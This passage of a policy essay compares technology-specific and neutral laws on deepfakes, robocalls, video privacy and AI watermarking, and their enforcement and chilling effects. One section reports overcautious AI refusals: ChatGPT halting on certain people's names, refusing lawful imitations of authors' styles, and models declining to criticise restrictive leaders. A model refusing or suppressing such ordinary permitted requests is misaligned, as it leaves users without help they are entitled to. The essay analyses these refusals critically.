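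The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose it, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. This figure does not measure how often campaigns ignore labelling laws, because state laws mostly apply to realistic fakes of real people. The videos included AI scenery that campaigns used in place of stock footage, and a generated sunrise or factory floor needs no label under those laws.

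Many deepfakes also fell outside the laws. One video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. Texas's 2019 ban applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election. Other states have no law or cover only certain sponsors, and federal law does not cover what state laws miss.

If more than 70 per cent of the 220 videos had no disclosure, at most 65 had one. Every campaign might have obeyed the labelling laws if they covered 65 videos or fewer, but if they covered 100, at least 35 videos broke them. A researcher could work out which videos the laws covered by sorting them by state, date, sponsor and whether they depict a real person. Until someone does, the figures show that campaigns seldom label AI voluntarily, but not whether they label it when a law requires it.

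## How each kind of law holds up over time

A law that survives a First Amendment challenge can still fail later if its wording no longer fits the technology or if Congress overrides it. Most deepfake statutes are too new to show how well their wording lasts. American statutes on robocalls, music recorders and video shops are at least three decades old, and parts of them are out of date.

### Two phrases in the robocall statute

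The TCPA, the 1991 robocall statute, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC applied that phrase to cloned voices in 2024. The statute also restricts calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system", a phrase that has held up much worse. Congress defined such a system by one of its components, as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them.

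Noah Duguid sued Facebook after he could not stop its texts about logins to an account he had never opened. Facebook's equipment sent the texts automatically, but to numbers stored in a database. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Facebook because the federal robocall ban defines an autodialer as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Duguid had argued that such generators were a "senescent technology", likely to become outdated quickly. The Court said this might be true, but it could not rewrite the statute "to update it for modern technology". Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* also describes the technology as obsolescent.

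Congress named the generator because machines that dialled at random could ring emergency lines, and machines that dialled in sequence could tie up every line at one business. A company that works through a list causes neither problem, though it can still annoy millions of people. The Court also had practical grounds for rejecting Duguid's reading, because it would have made an autodialler of virtually every modern mobile phone that can store and dial numbers. The old definition lets some unwanted texts through but protects ordinary phone users.

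It may also weaken part of the judgment against Steve Kramer. The ban on automated election calls with manipulated recordings uses the same definition, so if he hired a firm that dialled from a list of registered voters, he could argue that the ban did not apply. The damages he owes under the TCPA are based on the voice provision, which does not depend on that definition.

The dialler definition depends on how the machine works, so a caller can avoid it by using a list instead of a number generator and still cause the same nuisance. The voice provision covers what a person hears on answering the phone. It still fits when a clone replaces an actor's recording, because the change makes no difference to the listener.

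### A loophole for computers

Record companies feared digital copying because the thousandth copy sounds as good as the first. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 therefore required makers of a "digital audio recording device" to pay royalties and to build in a system that limits copies of copies.

In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), Judge O'Scannlain had to decide whether the Audio Home Recording Act covered the Rio, an early MP3 player. The Act covers a recording device only if its "primary purpose" is to copy digital musical recordings for private use, and it defines a digital musical recording as an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. The Senate's report on the bill gave compact discs, cassettes, long-playing records and mini-discs as examples of such objects.

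The Rio copied songs from a computer's hard drive. Because a hard drive also holds word processors and databases, it was not a "digital musical recording" under the Act, so the Rio was not a recording device under the Act. The Act did not cover the computer either, because copying music was not its primary purpose. The trial judge had resisted this reading because it would let any manufacturer avoid the Act by briefly passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole."

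The result was not obviously bad for the public. The Rio could not pass songs to another device, and the court thought that moving one's own music to a portable player was the kind of personal use Congress had wanted to protect. But the Act no longer controlled an increasingly common way of copying music. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's article *im in love with my car and the digital audio recording device* describes a later ruling that cars which copied CDs onto built-in hard drives also fell outside the Act, because the drives contained other programs.

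Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar weakness because its clause on voice-cloning tools depends on a tool's "primary purpose or function". A general AI model, much like the computer in the Rio case, can do what the legislature wanted to stop but mostly does other things. If people move from dedicated cloning apps to general assistants, the clause will cover a shrinking share of clones.

### From video tapes to a sports website

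In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress responded the next year with the Video Privacy Protection Act, which forbids a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what its customers watch unless they consent. Very few people rent video tapes now, but the Act is still in use because its definition of a provider covers suppliers of video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials" (U.S. Code, *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, 2011). That last phrase lets plaintiffs apply the Act to online video.

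Michael Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He alleges that Paramount told Facebook what he had watched so that companies could target advertising at him. The argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *SALAZAR V. PARAMOUNT GLOBAL* (2026) is over the meaning of "consumer", which the Act defines to include any "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider. Kunzelman (2026), in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, reports that two appeals courts have counted subscribers to anything the provider offers as consumers, while two others have counted only those who subscribe to something audiovisual. A newsletter subscriber may not qualify under the narrower reading.

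At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and said that Paramount could ask for consent or stop selling the information. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many capable trial judges had rejected Salazar's literal reading. Ford (2026) thought the justices favoured the privacy side (*The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*).

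The judges may be reluctant partly because the damages can be so large. The Act sets them at $2,500 per violation, which has led to many recent class actions, according to law.co.il's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear an Appeal Concerning the Video Privacy Protection* (2026). At that rate, a video shop that disclosed the records of 2,000 customers in 1988 would have owed $5 million, while a website that discloses the records of 2 million subscribers could owe $5 billion. Congress chose the sum with shops in mind, but it now applies to websites, where one line of code can send every visitor's viewing history to an advertiser.

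### Texas and the word "video"

In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* defines the term as a video, made with intent to deceive, that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. An earlier draft covered only videos created with artificial intelligence, but a House committee removed that limit, according to the Texas Legislature's *BILL ANALYSIS*. The law therefore applies to a deceptive video however it was made, but it does not cover a faked photograph or a cloned voice on the telephone, like the one in Kramer's calls.

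Texas's later law on sexual deepfakes also covered only videos. The Reason Foundation's *Texas amends non-consensual sexual deepfake law to include images* calls this a loophole, which legislators closed in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441* extended the offence to "deep fake media", which includes photographs and digital images.

The Texas Legislature did not update the election law. In the same session, the Senate passed *S.B. No. 893*, which would have extended the law to fake audio and some misleading images. According to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, the House sent the bill to the elections committee on 9 April 2025 and took no further action. In the Texas Tribune's *Once again, Texas Legislature unlikely to pass ethics legislation this year* (2025), campaign lawyer Andrew Cates said ethics bills are hard to pass because they affect how politicians get elected. Paul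 Ohm's argument for technology-specific laws depends on legislators making such updates, which those in Texas did for victims of sexual deepfakes but not for a rule about their own campaigns.

Amending an outdated definition can also make it too broad. Another 2025 bill before the Texas Legislature would have replaced "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media", a term that included text made with generative AI "or other computer software" and intended to deceive. The bill would also have dropped the requirement that the material appear to show a real person. Under that wording, a candidate who typed a misleading leaflet on a word processor could have committed the offence.

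Current laws on AI repeat most of the older drafting choices.

| What the older wording depends on | How it aged | A current law with a similar approach |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as a number generator | Callers could use stored lists instead | The EU's heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| A device's primary purpose | General-purpose computers escaped | Tennessee's clause on cloning tools |
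| A medium, such as video | Cloned voices and still images escaped | The Take It Down Act, which covers only visual depictions |
| An example and "similar" things | Still applies, with disputes about its limits | Canada's definition, which names AI as one means of making a fake |
| What the audience hears or sees | Applied to cloned voices without amendment | England's offence, which covers a picture that "appears to show" someone |

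The first three approaches are riskier, though a legislature can reduce the risk. Developers may learn to build an equally capable model with fewer operations than the 10^25 threshold, but the European Commission can change that threshold without a new statute. Minnesota's law has the opposite problem because it exempts tools that need "technical skill," and fewer tools will need it as software gets easier to use.

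### When neutral wording stretches too far

Broadly worded statutes last longer, but their effect can change a great deal. Ohm made this point about surveillance law in a 2010 article. A surveillance statute strikes a balance between the police and the people they watch, and a new technology can upset that balance even if the wording stays the same.

In 1986 Congress let investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled under much looser requirements than those for a wiretap. In 2001 it extended the rule to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also covers the internet. A week of someone's online connections can reveal far more about them than a week of dialled numbers, but the police can get both under the same loose requirements.

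The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also from 1986, makes it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. Few Americans used a computer at work when Congress passed it. As computer use spread, the Act came to apply to nearly everyone rather than becoming obsolete. The government's reading could have made it a crime for an employee to read the news on an office computer against company rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected that reading, partly because it would have covered a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

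The section of Texas's election code that contains the 2019 video ban also has an older offence of misrepresenting the true source of a campaign message. The older offence does not mention technology, would fit a call like Kramer's well, and could have covered cloned voices indefinitely. But in *Ex parte Stafford* (2023) a state appeals court struck it down as too broad under the First Amendment, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024). Texas's highest criminal court then agreed to review the decision.

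A general law can also obstruct a useful product that its drafters did not foresee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours neutral laws, gives the example of federal vehicle rules, which regulators have had to reconsider so that companies can test self-driving cars. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lifts certain rules for a limited time and monitors the results.

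### Dickinson's case for waiting

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument for leaving the law alone. Dickinson thinks new technology tends to produce wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota law that required elevator operators to have a licence, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson starts from the claim that general law is usually adequate. In 1983 a Georgia court considered the case of a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The directory's publisher could be liable for libel even though nobody had meant to insult the shop. Dickinson reasons that a chatbot's mistake is a similar problem, because liability for defamation depends on whether someone published a falsehood through their own fault, whether or not a human wrote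 it.

Dickinson then argues that legislators cannot know enough to improve on this. A ban on political deepfakes may protect some voters from deception and deprive others of a parody that would have changed their minds. He says nobody knows which effect is larger, and a statute turns a guess into a rule that is hard to repeal. Large companies also help write the rules and can more easily afford to comply with them than their rivals can. In 2018 California's legislature rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot measure, and industry lobbyists softened the text. Dickinson accepts some change but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

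The history of the autodialler and Texas's failure to update its election law both support his argument. His warning about industry influence fits deepfake legislation less well, since xAI had little control over Minnesota's nudification ban and is suing to stop it.

The Video Privacy Protection Act is a harder case for him. Congress passed it within about a year of a scandal and named the technology of the day, which is the kind of hurried lawmaking he warns about, yet it has given people a usable claim for 38 years. New York's privacy law of 1903 is harder still. The state's highest court had refused to adapt the common law for Abigail Roberson, whose face was on the flour posters. The legislature then created a general right itself, without waiting for judges, and the actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* could still use it 120 years later.

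Waiting also harms particular people. Dickinson concedes that general law may leave someone injured by an AI system with nothing if they cannot prove anybody's fault, and he considers private insurance the more efficient remedy. Insurance is a reasonable remedy for a car crash, where the main losses are repairs and medical bills, but it does little for a woman whose fabricated nude is circulating at her office. She needs someone to take the picture down and a law that lets police act against the man who made it.

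Delay is especially harmful in criminal law, since a later amendment cannot help victims like the women in the Halifax case. A court can adapt civil law for the first plaintiff who sues, but Canadian judges could not extend a criminal definition in the same way. Dickinson's advice is therefore much better for fraud and defamation, where usable law already exists, than for intimate images, where several countries had a clear gap. Adding the words "or appears to show" would fill that gap and meet his own test of a modest and general change.

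### Override by Congress

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress can displace a state statute however well it is drafted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict AI systems. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

President Trump tried another route with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft was to exempt state child-safety laws, which might preserve a ban on fabricated nudes of children but not necessarily of adults.

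The proposals before Congress in 2026 differ on whether to override state laws. The NO FAKES Act would override future state laws on digital replicas. Three major bills on the most advanced AI models would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. None of the three was law by early December.

The proposed 2025 freeze is still the best guide to how Congress might separate general laws from AI-specific ones, because its text made an exception for general laws. Cato argues that this exception would have left states with plenty to enforce, since laws on fraud and discrimination already apply to AI. It says the proposals targeted laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. But under the House text, a state could impose a design rule or civil liability on an AI system through a "generally applicable" law only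 if that law treated other systems with comparable functions in the same way. A separate exception exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

Three statutes show how hard the House wording would have been to apply.

| Statute | Reason it might survive | Reason it might not | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's privacy law (1903) | Covers any use of a person's voice or picture in advertising | A consent rule restricts what a cloning service can sell | Survives |
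| Texas's S.B. 441 (2025) | Makes producing or distributing a sexual deepfake a crime | Makes owners of some AI nudification apps liable for damages | The crime survives, but the clause on apps probably does not |
| Minnesota's nudification ban (2026) | Covers any website or software | Exempts tools that need technical skill and carries only civil penalties | Unclear |

New York's law is the easy one, because an advertiser needs the same written consent for a photograph, a recording or a clone.

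The Texas act would survive only in part. Its criminal offence would survive under the exception for criminal penalties. Its clause on nudification apps carries no such penalty and applies only to an "artificial intelligence application", so it would not treat AI apps and non-AI apps that do the same job equally. Another civil clause, on people who make or share the images, has a much better chance of surviving because it covers material made with AI "or other computer software". A victim in Texas might therefore keep her claim against the man who shared a picture but lose her claim against the company whose app produced it.

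Minnesota's ban depends on what "comparable functions" means. xAI could say that Photoshop and Grok can produce the same nude picture and that Minnesota punishes only Grok's owner. The state could reply that their functions are not comparable because Photoshop requires hours of skilled work and Grok requires only a one-sentence prompt. Both are fair readings, and the House text gave judges no way to choose between them.

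The exception for criminal penalties would also have given legislators an odd incentive to add them. Minnesota could have made its ban safer from override by making violations a crime, but that would have weakened its defence against xAI's First Amendment challenge, where it helps the state that the act is purely civil.

A "primary purpose" test like the one Cato describes would be simpler, but a judge would still have to decide whether to look at a whole act or at each clause. The Texas act's main purpose is to protect people from sexual images, but the purpose of its clause on apps is to regulate one kind of AI. Cato proposes that Congress expressly allow states to update general laws to mention AI without losing the exception. That would protect mixed laws, including amendments like Iowa's that extend an old offence to fabricated images.

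Neither test measures how heavily a law burdens AI companies. Cato points out that state laws on data privacy and children's online safety would probably count as general, even though they could significantly affect how companies build and sell AI. A short labelling rule for AI-generated advertisements might be overridden while a demanding privacy statute stayed in force. State legislators worried about override would have good reason to leave AI out of a bill's text, as the Texas committee did in 2019, even if AI was the only reason for writing the bill.

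## Enforcement gaps and chilling effects compared

A statute can survive new technology, court challenges and action by Congress and still do nothing for a victim if nobody enforces it. Victims in the cases so far went without a remedy because no law covered the act, nobody could find the offender, the offender was abroad or could not pay, or the authorities lacked the money or the will to act.

| Cause of the gap | Example | Would a new AI offence for users help? | Other remedies |
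|---|---|---|---|
| No law covers the act | The fabricated nudes in Halifax | Yes, for later victims | A neutral amendment, such as "or appears to show" |
| Nobody can find the offender | The Arup theft | No | More investigators; duties on companies that are easier to find |
| The offender is abroad or cannot pay | Rotondo before his holiday; Lovo after its bankruptcy | No | Extradition; making a bank or insurer pay |
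| The authority lacks money or will | Fraud policing in England | Seldom | Funding; a right for victims to sue |

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose thieves with cloned voices cheat 1,000 people. Existing law covers 95 per cent of the cases, police identify the thief in 10 per cent of those, half of the identified thieves are within reach, and prosecutors have time for 40 per cent of the thieves within reach. That produces 19 prosecutions. A new statute that covered every case would raise the total to 20, while doubling the share of thieves whom police identify would raise it to 38. In Canada before July 2026, the intimate-image offence covered almost no cases of fabricated nudes, so better policing alone could not have produced convictions for that offence.

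Police have too few fraud investigators. The House of Commons Justice Committee complained in 2022 that fraud made up about 40 per cent of crime in England and Wales but received 2 per cent of police funding. An AI-specific offence would add to the same officers' work. It might make them slightly more willing to act, since an officer who has never handled a deepfake could see at once that the complaint describes a crime. But the FTC took on enforcement of 48-hour removals with a flat budget, and a regulator can also change its mind, as the FTC did about Rytr.

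A duty on toolmakers can do more than a duty on users, because police need not identify the user. General law can sometimes impose such a duty. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, relying largely on California's unfair-competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. By mid-2025, one company had settled, and the city attorney reported that ten sites were offline or no longer available in California. But an operator can reopen under another name, and a toolmaker in an uncooperative country is as hard to reach as a user there.

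### Prosecutions under FOSTA

The closest historical test of a technology-targeted law is the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which Congress passed in 2018. Legislators wanted to reach websites that carried prostitution ads, including some placed by traffickers. FOSTA removed part of those sites' protection under Section 230 and made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. An operator faces up to 25 years in prison for promoting the prostitution of five or more people, or for recklessly disregarding that the site contributes to sex trafficking.

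*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled such sites. Prosecutors used FOSTA's aggravated offence in only one, against the owner of cityxguide.com in June 2020. They had charged FOSTA's basic offence in another case in 2019, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count before it reached the jury. FOSTA also let victims sue, but by March 2021 only one person had done so, for $26 million, and the court had dismissed the case.

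Justice Department officials told GAO that FOSTA was still new and could not apply to earlier conduct. They said prosecutors had done well with older charges, mainly money laundering and a racketeering statute that covers the use of interstate facilities to promote prostitution. Federal authorities had used such charges in their biggest case, against the operators of Backpage, the largest site in the market. The authorities seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law.

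The officials did see some use for the new offence. Its 25-year maximum is longer than the 5, 10 or 20 years that the older statutes typically carry, and a prosecutor who charges both the new offence and an older one could still win a conviction if one count fails. A law that leads to few prosecutions may also still deter people, since some operators may have closed their sites to avoid prosecution.

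According to GAO, many operators moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe, and buyers and sellers scattered across review boards, "sugar dating" sites and social media. Backpage had generally answered lawful requests for information. After it closed, the FBI found it much harder to identify and locate victims and traffickers, because foreign operators may ignore such requests and formal help from another government can take months or years.

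GAO warned that nobody can separate FOSTA's effects on the market from those of the Backpage seizure, because the two events came in the same week. Critics of the law have tended to overlook this. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that advocates were rallying behind GAO's findings, and The New Republic blamed the law for pushing sex workers' advertisements to the margins. The seizure alone could have caused much of that shift. Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, without any new statute, and the trade moved to Backpage.

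Craigslist also provides the clearest evidence that FOSTA chilled lawful speech. In March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the Backpage seizure, the company closed its entire American personals section, including ordinary dating ads. It said it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services.

The effects on sex workers are harder to measure. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), a study for the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, surveyed 98 people who worked online. About 72 per cent reported more economic instability after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The reported increase in violence is plausible because many of them had used sites to screen clients before meeting. But the respondents were not a random sample, there was no comparison group, and the survey, like GAO's work, could not separate the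 effects of the statute from those of the seizure of Backpage.

FOSTA is a good guide to how prosecutors would use a new AI fraud offence. They already have fraud charges that work, so they would probably use the new one rarely and mostly as an extra count, much as they used the Take It Down Act against James Strahler. FOSTA is a poor guide to laws on fabricated nudes, because several countries had no older offence that covered sharing a single fake.

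The risk that operators will move abroad is probably greater for nudification tools than it was for Backpage. A site that advertises sex has to attract buyers in a particular city, while a nudification site can serve users worldwide from one server, and a user who downloads an open-weight model needs no site at all. Driving out a large company also means losing its cooperation with the police, such as xAI's reports of child exploitation. But much less of value is lost when a nudification site closes, because very few people need a tool for undressing strangers, whereas sex workers used advertising sites to stay safe.

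### The names missing from ChatGPT

General laws can also lead companies to suppress lawful speech. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, also the name of a CNBC presenter; and Guido Scorza, an Italian privacy regulator.

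The block on Hood's name followed his threat to sue OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, this may have been the first such block. It was a separate filter on the chatbot's output, so developers using the same models through OpenAI's API could still get the blocked names.

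Zittrain asked OpenAI for an explanation and described the answer in an Atlantic article, which the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reprinted. The company told him that it blocked a "tiny number" of names because of privacy requests or persistent hallucinations. It had added the filter in early 2023 and left it largely unchanged, though it planned to build something more refined. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI had checked a few professors' names around 2023 and blocked his because of what ChatGPT invented about him. Adding his middle initial bypassed the filter.

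OpenAI gave a narrower explanation in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). A spokesman said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name within days.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI blocked names to avoid nuisance legal threats. That explanation fits Hood well but the others less well, since Turley had not sued and Zittrain had not complained. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, even though he was suing OpenAI at the time. A company also has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from inventing scandals about law professors. Even so, a publisher worried about liability might build a filter that removes every true sentence about a person to stop a few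 false ones.

The blocks also affected people who had no dispute with OpenAI. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone had also shown that an image containing a blocked name in faint lettering would end another user's session. Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal, complained that the program first defamed him and then erased him. American law gives him little help with the erasure, and Turley (2024) acknowledged in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that there is no established right to make a chatbot mention someone.

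At least one block lasted well beyond the publicity. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and got only the error message. It is unclear whether that block or the others remain in late 2026.

Copyright law may now be having a similar effect. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that ChatGPT was refusing to imitate both living and dead writers. *ChatGPT va refuser certaines consignes, mais c'est pour la bonne cause* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) attributes the refusals to copyright risk and adds that ChatGPT offers an alternative. Copyright protects an author's particular expression but generally not a style, so some of the refused requests would have produced lawful parodies and exercises.

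However, models can refuse requests for reasons other than a law's chilling effect. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could training on text from countries where censors had already removed such criticism.

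### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

An AI-specific law can burden people who have harmed nobody, because it can apply whenever they use the tool. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The duty covers audio, images, video and text, so it applies to harmless output such as a condolence letter as well as to a forged confession. The Act exempts tools from this duty if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

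A separate duty requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use the systems, to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For satire and art, a deployer need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work, whereas California's labelling rule for parody was much stricter.

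Under the Act, someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. This exempts a teenager who makes a joke video for friends, and it may also exempt the man with a grudge who cloned Norma Pell. His tool's provider would have to mark the files, but he could try to remove the marks. The labelling duty therefore falls mainly on newspapers, advertisers and campaigns, which are much easier to find and have more to lose by deceiving people than he does.

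The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which experts drew up with more than 187 participants, is a voluntary guide to compliance. It includes an optional EU icon for labels and will be reviewed at least every two years, which should help it keep up with changes in watermarking. Reed Smith reported in July that the code had been formally recognised as adequate, so companies that sign it have a fairly predictable way to comply.

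Text is the hardest material to mark, because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, each word determines a random division of the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the software nudges the model towards choosing a favoured word next. Someone who knows how the divisions are made can then count the favoured words. If each division favours half the vocabulary, about half the words in ordinary writing should be favoured. A text with 130 favoured words out of 200 is almost certainly marked, since chance would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. But chance would produce at least 13 favoured words out of 20, the same share, about 13 per cent of the time. The method is therefore much better at detecting a marked essay than a marked text message used for fraud.

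Companies have disagreed about whether to use such marks. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark ready but had not released it, partly because nearly 30 per cent of users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one and a rival did not. OpenAI said people could easily defeat the mark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and it worried that the mark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. Google was less hesitant, and in October 2024 its researchers reported a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses in which users rated marked and unmarked text about equally.

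The survey supports OpenAI's concern about losing customers better than it supports a claim about chilled speech. Some of those users may have been students who wanted to pass off AI essays as their own, and others may have meant to switch to another chatbot. The concern about second-language writers is more serious, because an employer who sees an AI mark may disregard a letter whose ideas are entirely the applicant's. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove OpenAI's commercial objection but not the concern about second-language writers. The mark would also still be easy to evade, so it would appear more often in the text of honest users than in that of determined deceivers.

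### Evidence on self-censorship

Researchers cannot count the videos that people decided not to make, so they have looked for indirect evidence of chilling effects. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Reading those articles was lawful, so the drop is good evidence that fear can deter lawful behaviour. But the study concerned government surveillance, and fear of a deepfake statute that most people have never read could be much weaker.

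In a 2017 survey, Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to government surveillance, corporate surveillance, a law against online bullying, and a personal legal notice about something they had posted. Government surveillance and the personal notice had the strongest chilling effects. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the survey is a better guide to the ranking than to the size of the effects. The ranking suggests that a removal system like the one in the NO FAKES Act could deter more speech than a criminal offence that prosecutors rarely use.

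The evidence about companies is firmer because researchers can test them. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century text with ten internet providers, then sent each a bogus copyright complaint. Seven removed the text. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield reported in 2016 that nearly 30 per cent of the copyright removal requests in a large sample were of questionable validity, and that about 4 per cent targeted material that did not match the work in the complaint. A questionable request is not necessarily wrong, and copyright complaints may differ from complaints about nudes. But both studies support the prediction that a company will often remove lawful material when refusing is riskier. The prediction holds for both neutral and AI-specific laws, since copyright law applies to any medium.

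### Speech that abuse suppresses

Unpunished abuse also silences people. Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, became the target of a pornographic deepfake in 2018 after she spoke publicly about a rape case. She later wrote that she had become far more cautious online and often censored herself. A deepfake can thus suppress political speech even when no election or candidate is involved.

Surveys suggest this reaction is common. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 27 per cent of American adults said they had decided not to post something online after seeing other people harassed. Amnesty International polled women in eight countries the same year. Of those who had experienced online abuse or harassment, about a third said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues.

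These figures are also limited because they rely on people's memories, and because "harassment" includes insults that no deepfake law would punish and that the First Amendment often protects. They show that abuse silences people, but not that a law would make them speak again. Danielle Citron and Penney addressed that question in a 2019 article, using Penney's survey, which suggested that a law against online abuse might make women more willing to share things online. That evidence depends on the same hypothetical questions as the evidence of chilling, so any doubt about one finding for that reason applies equally to the other.

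Deepfake laws probably differ in how much speech they protect and how much they deter. A ban on sharing realistic nudes without consent prevents little valuable speech, and it may help people like Ayyub to keep writing. A ban on deceptive videos of candidates does less to help its targets keep speaking, since most candidates have the staff, money and audience to reply. It can also deter people like Christopher Kohls from mocking them.
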